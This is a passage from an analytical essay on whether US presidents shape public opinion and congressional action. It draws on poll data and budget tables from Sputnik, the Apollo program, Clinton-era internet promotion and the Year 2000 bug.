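These weekly comparisons can mislead because journalists speculate about a State of the Union address before the president gives it, so coverage of a subject may rise before the speech that prompted it. Edwards and Wood also counted all the president's public statements, most of which few people notice. Peake and Matthew Eshbaugh-Soha argue that this may hide the effect of major televised addresses.

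Lovett, Bevan and Baumgartner (2015), in *Popular Presidents Can Affect Congressional Attention, for a Little While*, looked only at State of the Union addresses. They found that popular presidents could briefly draw Congress's attention to the topics they had stressed most, but unpopular presidents could not. The effect also depended on whether the president's party controlled Congress. Cummins found something similar for the public. Each sentence on health and social welfare went with a rise of 0.29 points when the president's party controlled Congress and 0.17 points when it did not. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and he found none for education. He suggested that an opposition with its own priorities, and a chance to reply on television, dilutes the president's message.

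### Why presidents campaign on popular issues

On July 27, 1981, Ronald Reagan promoted his tax cut in a televised address, less than two days before the House of Representatives was due to vote on it. Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker, thought his side had been winning until the speech. The next morning, calls supporting the cut flooded the office of Beverly Byron, a Democrat who then voted with Reagan. The bill passed by 238 votes to 195.

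Canes-Wrone (2001), in *The President's Legislative Influence from Public Appeals*, asked whether presidents regularly gain from such appeals. Her explanation of how they could does not require the president to change anyone's mind. Members of Congress respond to their party, their committees and lobbyists as well as to voters, and she argues that they give voters more weight when an issue is salient. A simple way to write this is as a weighted average:

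outcome = (1 − s) × C + s × V

Here C is what Congress would do if voters paid no attention, V is what voters want, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with salience. A speech raises s but barely changes V.

Suppose a president wants a large increase in an agency's budget. Congress on its own would raise it by 2 percent, and voters want 12 percent. If a speech raises s, the weight of voters' preferences in the outcome, from 0.2 to 0.7, the increase goes from 4 percent to 9 percent. But if voters want a 5 percent cut, the same speech turns an increase of 0.6 percent into a cut of 2.9 percent. The president therefore gains from speaking only when voters are closer to his position than Congress is.

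Canes-Wrone tested this on the budgets of 43 domestic agencies for the fiscal years 1958 to 1997. The law requires presidents to propose a budget for every agency, so they cannot avoid taking a position on awkward issues. She read all the nationally televised addresses from the period and found 87 cases in which a president promoted one of these budget proposals.

For six issues, including crime, drugs and the environment, she could also compare the proposals with polls on whether the country was spending too much or too little. A majority disapproved of the president's proposal in 23 percent of these 88 cases, but a president promoted such a proposal on television only once. The exception was Richard Nixon, who in 1972 wanted more money for NASA when 66 percent of people thought the country was spending too much on space. Her measure of approval generously counted anyone who did not want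 less spending as accepting an increase, but she reports similar results with a stricter measure.

When presidents made an appeal, the change in the agency's budget came 12 to 13 percentage points closer to what they had asked for. If a president asked for 20 percent more and Congress would otherwise have given 2 percent more, the appeal would bring the increase to about 15 percent. The estimate has a standard error of more than 6 points, so the true gain could be anything from less than 1 point to about 25.

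The gain is hard to measure because presidents tend to make appeals when they expect to lose, so even an effective appeal may be followed by a poor result. Canes-Wrone dealt with this by estimating the decision to speak and the result in Congress together. She needed a factor that makes an appeal more likely but does not affect the result in any other way, and chose the agency's size, because a larger agency matters more to the overall budget. This choice is questionable because the budgets of large agencies probably change by smaller percentages from year to year, which would tend to bring Congress's figure closer to the president's even without a speech. If so, her estimate is too high.

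Another political scientist, Samuel Kernell, has argued that public appeals can make legislation harder to pass, because members of Congress find it harder to compromise once voters are watching. Failures such as Clinton's health care plan seem to support him. But if presidents take their hardest fights to the public, many appeals will fail even if an appeal usually improves a bill's chances. In her later book *Who Leads Whom?* (2005), Canes-Wrone concludes that public appeals shift policy toward what the majority wants, and that presidents rarely follow public opinion unless they already agree with it.

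This choice of issues makes presidents look more persuasive than they are. A president might have ten proposals, five with 65 percent support and five with 35 percent, and give televised speeches only about the popular five. Polls would then show majorities for all five, and Congress might pass several of them. A reporter who looked only at those five would conclude that he had won the public over, though nobody had changed their mind.

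Canes-Wrone's estimate is therefore little guide to what would happen if a president made a televised appeal for one of the unpopular five. By her argument, the appeal would probably reduce his chances of success, because members of Congress would pay more attention to voters who disagreed with him. Presidents sometimes take that risk, as Reagan did over the Contras, but her data did not cover foreign policy.

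### A smaller and friendlier audience

Until the 1980s, a president who asked for time on television could expect all the main networks to carry the speech at once. Viewers, whom Kernell calls captive, had little else to watch, and few turned off the set. Cable then gave them other channels. Kernell and Rice report that the share of television homes with cable or satellite rose from 6 percent in 1971 to 88 percent in 2009. Nixon could usually expect more than half the country's households to watch a prime-time address, while Clinton and George W. Bush could expect fewer than a third.

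People could also have stopped watching because they had lost interest in politics or trust in politicians. Baum and Kernell (1999), in *Has Cable Ended the Golden Age of Presidential Television?*, tested both explanations and concluded that cable was responsible. Kernell and Rice later fitted a formula to the ratings of 32 addresses between 1971 and 2007:

rating = 3.54 + 0.75 B + 0.39 A − 0.009 × A × B

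The rating is the percentage of television homes that watched, B is the percentage of homes without cable or satellite, and A is the president's approval rating. For a president with 50 percent approval, the formula gives a rating of about 51 when 94 percent of homes had neither cable nor satellite, and about 27 when 12 percent had neither.

The last term means that approval matters more as cable spreads. When people can change the channel, those who dislike the president are more likely to do so. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about Reagan in his second term about as sharply as they later did about Clinton and Bush, but they watched his speeches in similar numbers. By 2007, supporters of the president's party were about 12 points more likely than supporters of the other party to say they had watched. Presidents were losing the people who liked them least, who moved the most in the experiments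 by Howell and colleagues.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Kernell and Rice had to rely on what people told pollsters, and over the years more people said they had watched than Nielsen's ratings could account for. If a president's supporters are especially likely to exaggerate, the real gap is smaller.

Wattenberg (2004), in *The Changing Presidential Media Environment*, found that the remaining audience was also heavily skewed toward older people, with young adults less and less likely to follow what the president does. But *The Short-Term Effect of Going Public*, a study of surveys from before and after speeches, points out that people who still watch are more likely to take part in politics. A speech to a small audience may still reach many of the people who write to their senators.

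A smaller audience probably weakens a president's influence on the public's agenda too. Cummins cites a 2005 study by Garry Young and William Perkins that linked the two. Trump's 2026 State of the Union address had roughly 200 words on AI, or about a dozen sentences. At the rates Cummins found for education and health, that would raise the share of people naming an issue by 2 or 3 points. But those rates come from 1954 to 2000, and the effect in 2026 was probably smaller because fewer people watched. Trump's address drew 32.6 million viewers, compared with just over 53 million for Clinton's in 1998, when the population was smaller.

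Presidents can now reach people through social media without asking the networks for time, but researchers know less about how this affects the agenda. An essay on Bunk, a website about American history, argued during the 2024 campaign that television still determines which stories spread online. Clips suggesting that Joe Biden was in decline had circulated on social media throughout his presidency, but they became the main story only after more than 51 million people watched him struggle in a televised debate. This is only one example, and a debate attracts more viewers than most speeches.

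Endres, Panagopoulos and Green (2020) compared Democrats' and Republicans' weekly ratings of companies that Trump had criticized on Twitter. The criticism usually had a strong immediate effect, pushing apart the two parties' ratings of firms that they had previously rated much the same, and the effect subsided after a few months. They measured opinions of the firms rather than attention to them, but the effect faded about as quickly as the ones Cohen found for speeches.

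## The space race

Two American presidents tried within four years to shape public opinion on space. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the country. In May 1961 John F. Kennedy asked it to pay for landing a man on the Moon. Surveys suggest neither changed many minds. Eisenhower failed to reassure the politicians and editors who were most alarmed. Congress gave Kennedy nearly all the money he wanted, although most people told pollsters they would not spend it.

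### Eisenhower and Sputnik

Sputnik worried officials mainly because of the rocket that carried it. The Soviet Union had announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Eisenhower had a private reason to worry less. He wanted to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries, and Sputnik had crossed many borders without any government protesting. According to a NASA history, Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told him on October 8 that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

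Eisenhower could hardly explain this in public. At a press conference the next day he said only that the satellite posed no additional threat and that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". Many people took this to mean he was out of touch. Richard Russell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon". Robert Hotz, the editor of Aviation Week, wrote that such decisions should not be left to "a clique of leaders in an ivory tower or on a golf course". Some of the alarm was partisan. Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that the Democratic Congress now condemning Eisenhower for skimping on defense had cut the defense budget by about $2 billion over his objections.

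The wider public took the news more calmly. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, collected surveys from the period and presented them at a Washington seminar, which is summarized in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). He published a fuller analysis in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 percent of its sample thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 percent thought the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took nearly four months.

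People were calm partly because they knew very little about satellites. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of earth satellites. In Baltimore, 60 percent had heard of them, but only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what they were, and these figures hardly changed after Sputnik despite the enormous press coverage. In Zaller's terms, most people never received the information that might have frightened them.

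Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged the public's mood from the newspapers. He may have made the public sound slightly too relaxed. Half of a Gallup sample in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik had damaged American prestige, and nearly half of those in the Opinion Research survey thought their country was behind. Other accounts describe more alarm. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* compares Sputnik's effect on public opinion to Pearl Harbor's, and a US Information Agency report, written less than two weeks after the launch and republished by NASA, described near-hysteria in the United States. But that report was an informal analysis, and Michael's surveys are better evidence of what ordinary people thought. Michael Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, also disputes the story of public terror,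 according to Bunk.

Eisenhower can't be credited with the public's calm, because none of the surveys Michael cited asked people how dangerous Sputnik was both before and after the press conference. People who barely knew what a satellite was also probably needed little calming.

Politicians' alarm led to a Senate inquiry and a civilian space agency. Lyndon Johnson, the leader of the Senate Democrats, began planning the inquiry on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides. His subcommittee held 20 meetings between November 1957 and January 1958 and agreed unanimously on 17 recommendations (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976, *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*). Its report called for more spending on space and missiles. Eisenhower sent Congress a bill for the agency in April 1958 and signed the final version in July, and NASA opened on October 1.

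In September 1958 Eisenhower also signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to schools and colleges had struggled for years to pass it in Congress, and Sputnik let them present it as a matter of national security. American Heritage credits the satellite with starting a concerted drive to improve American research and learning. Eisenhower was reacting to events and the press throughout, as Edwards and Wood later found presidents usually do.

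### Kennedy's request and the polls

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. According to Arnold's case study for the National Defense University, a leaked government report had already found that people in allied countries were losing confidence in the United States. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade.

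Kennedy spoke openly of "very heavy costs" and said that if Americans were unwilling to bear them, "we should decide today and this year" (quoted in Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*).

Gallup told people that month that a Moon landing would cost an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 per person, and asked, "Would you like to see this amount spent for this purpose, or not?" Gallup (2005) reports that 33 percent said yes, 58 percent said no and 9 percent had no opinion. Gallup dates the poll only to May, so the interviews may have taken place before or after Kennedy's speech, and the results cannot show whether he had changed support for the spending. The Moon program, which NASA named Apollo, eventually cost $25.8 billion, well below the estimate.

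*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects the polls that followed. The table combines some of its figures with others from Gallup (1999), The New Atlantis and Good Morning America.

| Date | Question, in brief | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon? | 33 | 58 |
| 1964 | Go all out to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26 | 66 |
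| 1965 | Do everything possible, regardless of cost, to be first? | 39 | – |
| July 1967 | Favor the effort to reach the Moon? | 43 | 46 |
| July 1969 | Was Apollo worth the expense? | 53 | – |
| July 24–29, 1969 | Set money aside to land an astronaut on Mars? | 39 | 53 |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39 | 56 |
| 1979 | Has the space program brought enough benefits to justify its costs? | 41 | 53 |
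| July 1994 | Same question | 47 | 47 |
| July 1999 | Same question | 55 | 40 |

The "no" answer in the 1964 poll was that beating the Russians was "not too important". Only the last three rows repeat a question, so only they can strictly show a shift in opinion. The other rows show that support for paying was usually a minority view, however pollsters worded the question.

Launius found that a majority opposed government spending on Moon trips in virtually every poll, with October 1965 as the one exception. "Majority" is a little strong, since opponents outnumbered supporters by only 46 to 43 percent in July 1967. July 1969, when Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed, was the only time he found more than half saying Apollo was worth the cost. That 53 percent is barely distinguishable from an even split if the pollster interviewed about 1,000 people, because the margin of error would then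 be 3 points.

The Moon landing did not make people want to pay for a mission to Mars. Within days, Gallup found that 53 percent opposed funding one. In April 1970, 56 percent told Harris that the landing had not been worth it. Part of the fall in support from 53 to 39 percent may come from the wording of the question, which gave a cost of $4 billion a year for nine years. That makes $36 billion, roughly what Congress gave NASA for all its work over nine years and well above the cost of Apollo. The Apollo 13 accident also happened in April 1970.

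Support was highest after successful flights rather than presidential speeches. Edward White made the first American spacewalk in June 1965. Three weeks later, Gallup found that 47 percent of Americans thought their country led in space research and 24 percent thought Russia did. The two had been tied at 38 percent in Gallup's 1961 polling. The October 1965 majority came a few months after the spacewalk. After Apollo 8 carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, about 30 percent of Americans wanted the country to do more in space and about 30 percent wanted it to do less, according to Scientific American. By the time of the landing, "do more" had fallen back to about 20 percent and "do less" had risen to about 40. There were too few polls to be sure of the pattern, but they suggest that achievements changed opinion for only a matter of months.

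### What Congress paid

The federal fiscal year then began in July, so the 1962 budget was the first that Kennedy's speech could affect. Eisenhower had requested $1.11 billion for NASA. Kennedy raised the request in March 1961 and again on May 26, the day after his speech, to $1.78 billion, 61 percent more than Eisenhower's figure. By July 21, Congress had authorized the full amount as a ceiling. In August it appropriated, or provided, about 6 percent less. It added more money the following year.

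The figures for NASA as a whole come from Van Nimmen and colleagues. Dreier rebuilt the Apollo figures from old budget documents in *A new accounting for Apollo* because the table most people copy is full of errors. They show the money NASA committed each year, including some carried over from earlier appropriations.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Cut by Congress | Committed to Apollo ($ million) |
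|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 965 | 964 | 0.1% | 299 |
| 1962 | 1,940 | 1,825 | 5.9% | 881 |
| 1963 | 3,787 | 3,674 | 3.0% | 2,001 |
| 1964 | 5,712 | 5,100 | 10.7% | 3,173 |
| 1965 | 5,445 | 5,250 | 3.6% | 3,197 |
| 1966 | 5,260 | 5,175 | 1.6% | 3,334 |
| 1967 | 5,012 | 4,968 | 0.9% | 3,375 |
| 1968 | 5,100 | 4,589 | 10.0% | 3,005 |

NASA's appropriation rose more than fivefold in four years. Congress approved most of the record 1965 budget in 1964, the year when only 26 percent of people wanted to go all out to beat the Russians to the Moon. In 2025 dollars the whole of Apollo cost about $309 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

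After the peak, the budget and public support fell together. Launius reports that in the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut spending on space and 16 percent wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, 40 percent wanted cuts and 14 percent wanted increases. Appropriations fell by 13 percent between 1965 and 1968. Under Wlezien's thermostat model, demand for cuts should have fallen once the government began making them. If the model holds here, the amount of space exploration people wanted must have fallen faster than the amount they were getting. That is plausible, given that Newsweek wrote in 1966 that the Vietnam War and the condition of the poor and the cities made spaceflight look like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence".

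### Whether Kennedy sold the Moon

James Kauffman, a scholar of rhetoric, makes the best-known case for Kennedy as a persuader. In *Selling Outer Space*, he describes how the administration and the media presented space as a new frontier, a story Americans already knew and loved. He argues that the public's fascination with a manned Moon mission encouraged Congress to spend enormous sums on it.

A campaign is unlikely to explain the first and most important vote, because Congress authorized the full amount only eight weeks after the speech. Vice President Johnson had spent the weeks before the speech building a consensus among the leading figures in government and business whose agreement mattered, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, a copy of a NASA history.

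If the campaign had worked, public support for funding the Moon program should have grown between 1961 and 1963, and Congress should have found it easier to fund. The polls in Launius's collection show no lasting rise in support. In 1963 Congress cut NASA's budget request by 10.7 percent, the deepest cut since the agency's first year. Seattle Astronomy's *One-sided race to the Moon nearly derailed* (2015) reports that John Logsdon, the leading historian of Kennedy's decision, has said the Moon program was nearly undone that year.

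Kennedy's private remarks also suggest that he was not carried along by public enthusiasm. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I am not that interested in space." He said the spending had wrecked the budget and that only beating the Russians could justify it. Launius, who quotes the recording, concludes that Kennedy chose to go to the Moon for hard-edged political reasons and that the public generally acquiesced.

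A weaker form of Kauffman's argument is still plausible. Members of Congress read their mail and local newspapers as well as national polls, and enthusiasts may have been more vocal than the people who told Gallup they would rather not pay. The astronauts were popular, and the frontier story may have made opposing them uncomfortable and helped to keep opposition mild. Polls of what people would like to spend cannot measure how much they would mind if Congress spent more.

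### Liking space and disliking the bill

Launius also offers a reading that is kinder to Kennedy. In *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*, an article on Space.com, he says that 75 to 80 percent of people favor NASA and spaceflight when pollsters don't mention money. Even in 1961, the program was about twice as popular when the question left out the cost, according to The New Atlantis. On this reading, Kennedy did not need to persuade people to support the goal, and his difficulty was the price.

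Support for space programs tends to be lower when a poll question mentions the cost. In 2019, CBS asked the same people about both the goal and its cost. It found that 71 percent favored sending astronauts back to the Moon, but only 45 percent thought an extra $1.6 billion for doing so was a good use of money. Support also tends to be lower when a question compares space with other programs. In a 1965 Harris poll that was unusually favorable to space, between 51 and 58 percent still preferred to give the money to whichever alternative the pollster named.

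Michael Griffin, the head of NASA in 2005, objected that by asking about money in this way "you can get almost any answer you like". He had a point, because people have little idea what the program costs. In 1997 they guessed on average that NASA received 20 percent of the federal budget, when the true figure was under 1 percent. Even at the height of Apollo it was a little over 4 percent. Someone who thinks NASA takes a fifth of the budget may reasonably want to cut it, but might be content with its real size. But Congress was choosing between space and other uses of the same money, and the public usually preferred the other uses.

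People did not always support the program when a poll left out the price. According to The New Atlantis, more people opposed it than favored it in the Harris poll of July 1967, even though the question gave no figure. The public did like space exploration, but its enthusiasm varied, and by then the war and the riots in American cities were competing for its attention.

### Governing without a persuaded majority

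Most people in the 1960s did not care enough about the Moon to press the government over it. In 1965 only 4 percent put reaching it before Russia did among their top three priorities for the government. Canes-Wrone argues that voters have more influence in Congress when an issue is salient. If so, members would have been free to follow their own views, their committees and their local interests. A president whose plans Congress already favors may therefore do better when the public is mildly opposed but quiet than when it is aroused.

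The spending also created supporters. By 1962 NASA was paying 90 percent of its money to outside contractors, and the companies and towns that depended on those contracts had good reason to defend them. Apollo was easier to protect than the plans for what would follow it. According to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*, reproduced by Apollo Explorer, NASA asked for $5.58 billion for the 1967 budget, President Johnson cut this to $5.01 billion and Congress cut a little more, but Apollo was left almost untouched.

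Kennedy could rely on Congress because both parties saw the Soviet Union as a military and political rival. A Republican president had signed the law creating NASA after a Democratic senator's inquiry, and a Democratic president then expanded the agency. The rivalry helped Kennedy mainly by uniting elites and had less effect on the public. In the Harris polls of 1965 and 1967, the Russian presence in space appears to have raised support for the American program only slightly, though the comparison relies on two differently worded questions. On an issue that divided the parties, Congress's preference would often be far from the president's, and an indifferent public would not help him.

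Apollo also required little of most people beyond their taxes. Nobody had to change how they lived or accept limits on a product they used. A president proposing rules for a profitable industry would face opponents with far more to lose than Apollo's critics had.

Agreement between the parties was not enough on its own, either. In his first term, President Trump set the goal of returning astronauts to the Moon, and President Biden kept it. Dreier puts funding for the program, called Artemis, at about $6 billion a year after inflation since 2017, compared with roughly $42 billion a year for Apollo at its peak.

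## The internet and the Year 2000 bug

While Bill Clinton was president, from 1993 to 2001, the two parties largely agreed that Americans should get online and that private companies should build the internet. Late in the decade they also agreed that government and business had to repair their computers before the year 2000. Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, campaigned on both subjects with little organized opposition. Under Rottinghaus's theory, this should have given them an unusually good chance of persuading the public.

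### The information superhighway

In September 1993 the administration published a plan for a national computer network that private companies would build while the government funded research and wrote the rules. Gore called it the information superhighway. On January 11, 1994, he told a conference of industry, government and university leaders in Los Angeles that it could "save lives, create jobs" and bring a good education to everyone, according to the blog post *Al Gore Gives Birth to the Internet* (2014).

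In his 1996 State of the Union address, Clinton set the goal of connecting every classroom to the internet by 2000. Days later the Senate (91 to 5) and the House (414 to 16) passed a telecommunications law that entitled schools and libraries to cheaper connections. The share of public school classrooms with internet access rose from 3 percent in 1994 to 77 percent in 2000. In July 1997 the administration published a framework for electronic commerce, in which it asked governments to let private companies lead and to put no new taxes or tariffs on online trade.

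Gore's phrase took time to reach the public. In April 1994, three months after the Los Angeles speech, the polling company Harris asked 1,255 adults about the information superhighway. Only 34 percent had heard of it, and 11 percent of those, or about 4 percent of the public, thought they understood it quite well, according to *Five facts about what people think about the 'Information Superhighway'*. Among people who had heard of it, 61 percent thought it was a good idea and 8 percent a bad one.

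Gore's phrase caught on faster among elites. In May 1994, the Times Mirror Center, which later became the Pew Research Center, published a survey of more than 4,000 households. Its report, *Technology in the American Household* (1994), quotes Gore's comparison of the network with the printing press and uses his phrase in its headings.

Who went online depended mainly on money and education. In the 1994 survey, 21 percent of college graduates with family incomes of at least $50,000 used a modem, compared with 2 percent of people without a degree who earned under $30,000. A year later, Times Mirror Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995) reported that subscribers to online services had grown from 5 million to nearly 12 million, though only 3 percent of Americans had ever used the World Wide Web. Cheaper computers were drawing in younger people with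 middle incomes. Users and non-users identified with the parties in almost the same proportions, so Clinton's supporters were no quicker to follow his advice than anyone else.

Internet use continued to grow throughout the decade. In December 1998, 56 percent of adults had a computer at home and 66 percent of those used it to go online, according to Gallup (1999). That is 37 percent of all adults. By August 1999 the share had risen to 44 percent.

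Worry about computers changed little in the years when Gore was promoting them most. In 1994, 55 percent of people were concerned that others were using computers to invade their privacy. In 1995, half worried about this a lot or some. Experienced users worried less than other people in both years (47 percent compared with 57 percent in 1994, and 44 percent compared with 51 percent in 1995). Using computers may have reassured them, or people who worried less may have started using computers sooner. Surveys of different people each time cannot distinguish between these explanations. In 1995, 52 percent of the public favored laws to keep pornography off the internet and 41 percent opposed them.

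No study isolates the speeches' effect on public use or opinion of the internet. The two Times Mirror surveys were more than a year apart, and in that time computers became cheaper and online companies signed up millions of customers. The pattern is more consistent with growing access and experience than with persuasion. The administration may have influenced access through the discounts for schools, but that would be an effect of policy, not of the speeches.

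### Clinton and the Year 2000 bug

The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, was a much clearer test because Clinton was warning the public about a risk. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900, which could make them miscalculate dates and payments or stop working.

Some agencies had found the bug long before Clinton spoke about it. The Social Security Administration began repairs in 1989 because its pension forecasts already ran past 1999. Senators pressed for a single coordinator, and on February 4, 1998, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with more than 30 member agencies. He chose John Koskinen, a former White House budget official, to lead it.

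Clinton first spoke about the bug at length on July 14, 1998, at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. In the published text, *Remarks on the Year 2000 Conversion Computer Problem*, he said the bug could cause "a rash of annoyances", such as rejected credit cards, or could affect electricity, telephones and air travel. He set March 1999 as the deadline for repairing the government's own systems. He asked businesses to check their computers, share what they learned and tell customers honestly how the work was going. Citing a bank survey, he said about half of the small businesses that knew of the problem planned to do nothing about it.

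He also tried to avoid causing alarm, warning against both denial and "overreaction". He spoke on a weekday morning to people who were already working on the problem, and joked that he was usually preaching to the choir. Few members of the public are likely to have watched.

Members of Congress from both parties shared the platform. One of them, the Republican House subcommittee chairman Stephen Horn, had persistently criticized the administration for moving too slowly, according to Government Executive's *Clinton unveils Y2K strategy* (1998). Even some of the harshest critics praised the speech, though they wanted to see whether agencies would act on it, according to Nextgov's *Clinton speaks out on Y2K* (1998). Clinton promised in the speech to propose a law protecting companies that shared information about their repairs, and he signed one in October.

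That afternoon, in *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, Koskinen described his own work. He said the repair itself was simple but hard to manage, because programmers had to find every date in millions of lines of code, then test each system with every other system it exchanged data with. He attended monthly management meetings at the six agencies furthest behind and pushed them to put the repairs ahead of other computer work. The tax agency persuaded Congress to delay parts of a new tax law so its programmers could finish.

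### What Gallup found

Gallup asked the same questions five times between December 1998 and December 1999. The table gives the percentages from Gallup (1999).

| Date of poll | Had heard a great deal about Y2K | Expected major problems | Expected major problems personally | Would stockpile food and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 9–13, 1998 | 39 | 34 | 14 | 26 |
| Mar 5–7, 1999 | 56 | 21 | 9 | 39 |
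| Aug 25–29, 1999 | 64 | 11 | 7 | 36 |
| Nov 18–21, 1999 | 70 | 12 | 3 | 40 |
| Dec 16–19, 1999 | 67 | 7 | 3 | 42 |

The share of people who expected major problems fell by 27 points in a year, about six times the smallest change that two polls of this size can detect (4.4 points). Few shifts in opinion about a technology are as large or as well measured. Almost half of the fall came between December and March.

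The series cannot show what effect the July speech had, because it starts five months later, in December. Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected In Face Of Possible Year 2000 Computer* (1998) reported that 48 percent expected major problems in June 1998, but that poll offered only "major" and "only minor" as answers. The December poll added "no problems at all", which may explain some of the drop from 48 to 34 percent.

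Wording also affects how worried people seem. On December 28, 1999, Gallup asked how likely the bug was to cause major problems in the United States, directly or indirectly. Seven percent said "very likely" and another 30 percent "somewhat likely". Nine days earlier, only 7 percent had expected major problems. The trend in the table is more reliable than any single figure in it.

### Why people stopped worrying

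Gallup suggested in September 1999 that official reassurance was working. Government agencies, banks and utilities had spent months telling people that repairs were going well, and the share who were confident that the federal government would be ready had risen from 68 percent in December 1998 to 73 percent in March and 81 percent in August. Campaigners who wanted communities to prepare for serious failures also blamed federal public relations for the fall in worry, according to Utne Reader's *Leaders on Y2K Preparedness Gloomy Over Drop in Public Interest*.

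Some of the dates fit. On December 28, 1998, between Gallup's first two polls, Clinton announced that Social Security's systems were ready. On March 2, 1999, three days before the second poll, the leaders of the Senate's Y2K committee said on CNN that most problems were well under control, according to a columnist in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999). But the polls were months apart, and much else happened in between.

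Other evidence suggests that people did not simply believe what officials told them. In January 1999 half the public thought the bug would be fixed in time, but by July just over half thought it would not be, according to CBS News' *CBS Poll* (1999). Only 18 percent in the July poll expected major problems, so people could doubt that the repairs would be finished without being very worried. Koskinen planned to spend New Year's Eve on a flight from Washington to New York to show that flying was safe. In Gallup's polls, 47 percent of people in December 1998 and 51 percent a year later said they would avoid flying.

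Some specialists thought too much reassurance would backfire. Sandman (1999), in *Y2K*, advised officials that sounding too calm makes people more alarmed. Umpleby, a management scholar, argued that optimistic reports lost credibility once the government made preventing panic one of its goals. Gallup's figures show no such loss of confidence in the government, at least up to August 1999.

Worry may also have fallen because the repairs were making progress. The Office of Management and Budget reported in February 1999 that 79 percent of the government's critical systems were ready. Its next report gave 93 percent, so the government narrowly missed Clinton's March deadline. The share reached 99 percent in November (Dorobek, 1999, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*) and 99.9 percent in mid-December (Government Executive, 1999, *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000*).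 Fewer people expected major problems as these figures rose, but the decline was not steady. Between August and November, the repairs continued and the government's fiscal year 2000 began, which could have exposed some faults early, yet the share of people expecting major problems stayed at 11 or 12 percent.

The public could not inspect computer code, so people knew about repairs only through officials, companies and reporters. This makes the effects of reassurance and repairs on public opinion hard to separate, even in principle. If a president correctly announces that Social Security is ready, a poll cannot show whether people responded to the announcement or to the repairs themselves.

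The amount of press coverage cannot have frightened people overall, because worry fell while the share who had heard a great deal about the bug rose from 39 to 67 percent. The content of the coverage may have mattered more. Newspaper predictions ranged from minor inconvenience to the failure of electricity and food distribution, according to *Public response to Y2K* (2003). If stories became calmer during 1999, as the campaigners complained, the thoughts that came to mind when a pollster called would have become calmer too. Gallup asked how much people had heard but not what they had heard, so its data cannot test this. By the autumn some people were tired of the subject. In Wisconsin Public Radio/St. Norbert College's *The Wisconsin Survey* (1999), the share who thought there was too much coverage rose from 35 percent in spring to 51 percent in autumn, and the share who were concerned fell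 from 52 to 27 percent.

In the same survey, the share of people in Wisconsin who wanted the government to do more about the bug fell from 47 percent in spring to 28 percent in the fall. This looks like a thermostatic response to repairs the government had nearly finished. But people had also become less worried, so the total amount of action they wanted had probably fallen too.

Worry about the Year 2000 bug also fell outside the United States. In *Time will tell*, Kuttschreuter and Gutteling (2004) surveyed Dutch people ten months before the date change and again a few weeks before it. By the second survey, people saw less risk and had more faith that they and their society could deal with the problem. In New Zealand, the share of people who were concerned fell from 48 to 35 percent between June and September 1999, according to Scoop's *Massive Y2K Survey* (1999). Worry in the United States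 would therefore probably have fallen without Clinton's speeches. But the Netherlands and New Zealand were also repairing computers and informing their citizens, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether official reassurance works in general.

New Zealand's government ran a television campaign telling households to store food and water, and 92 percent of people saw it. Afterwards 69 percent felt confident that their household would be all right, and only 7 percent were quite worried. The share who had made plans rose from 37 to 55 percent in three months. This is the best sign that a government can encourage people to prepare without frightening them, although there was no comparison group that had not seen the advertisements.

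American officials gave similar advice, telling people to stock up as they would for a bad storm. When Gallup read out a list of precautions, the share who said they would stockpile food and water rose from 26 to 42 percent over the year. When Gallup asked people to name precautions themselves, the share who mentioned food stayed near 20 percent, and about half said they planned nothing. Gallup's prompting probably accounted for most of the apparent preparation.

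### Party agreement and a fixed date

Politicians from both parties gave the public much the same message. The Senate's Y2K committee had a Republican chairman, Robert Bennett, and a Democratic vice-chairman, Christopher Dodd. In the 1998 budget dispute, the parties argued about how to pay for the repairs, not whether to make them. Nobody prominent had a reason to tell Republicans that Clinton had invented the problem, as some did with climate change, on which he was campaigning in the same years.

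This agreement lasted through a bitter period in American politics. The House of Representatives impeached Clinton on December 19, 1998, six days after Gallup's first poll, and the Senate acquitted him in February. Between the first poll and the March poll, the share of Americans who expected major problems fell by 13 points. Gallup did not publish the results by party, but Clinton's supporters could hardly have produced the fall alone. Democrats were about a third of the public, so if only they had changed their minds, the share of them who expected major problems would have had to fall by about 39 points, which is impossible if they began anywhere near the national figure of 34 percent.

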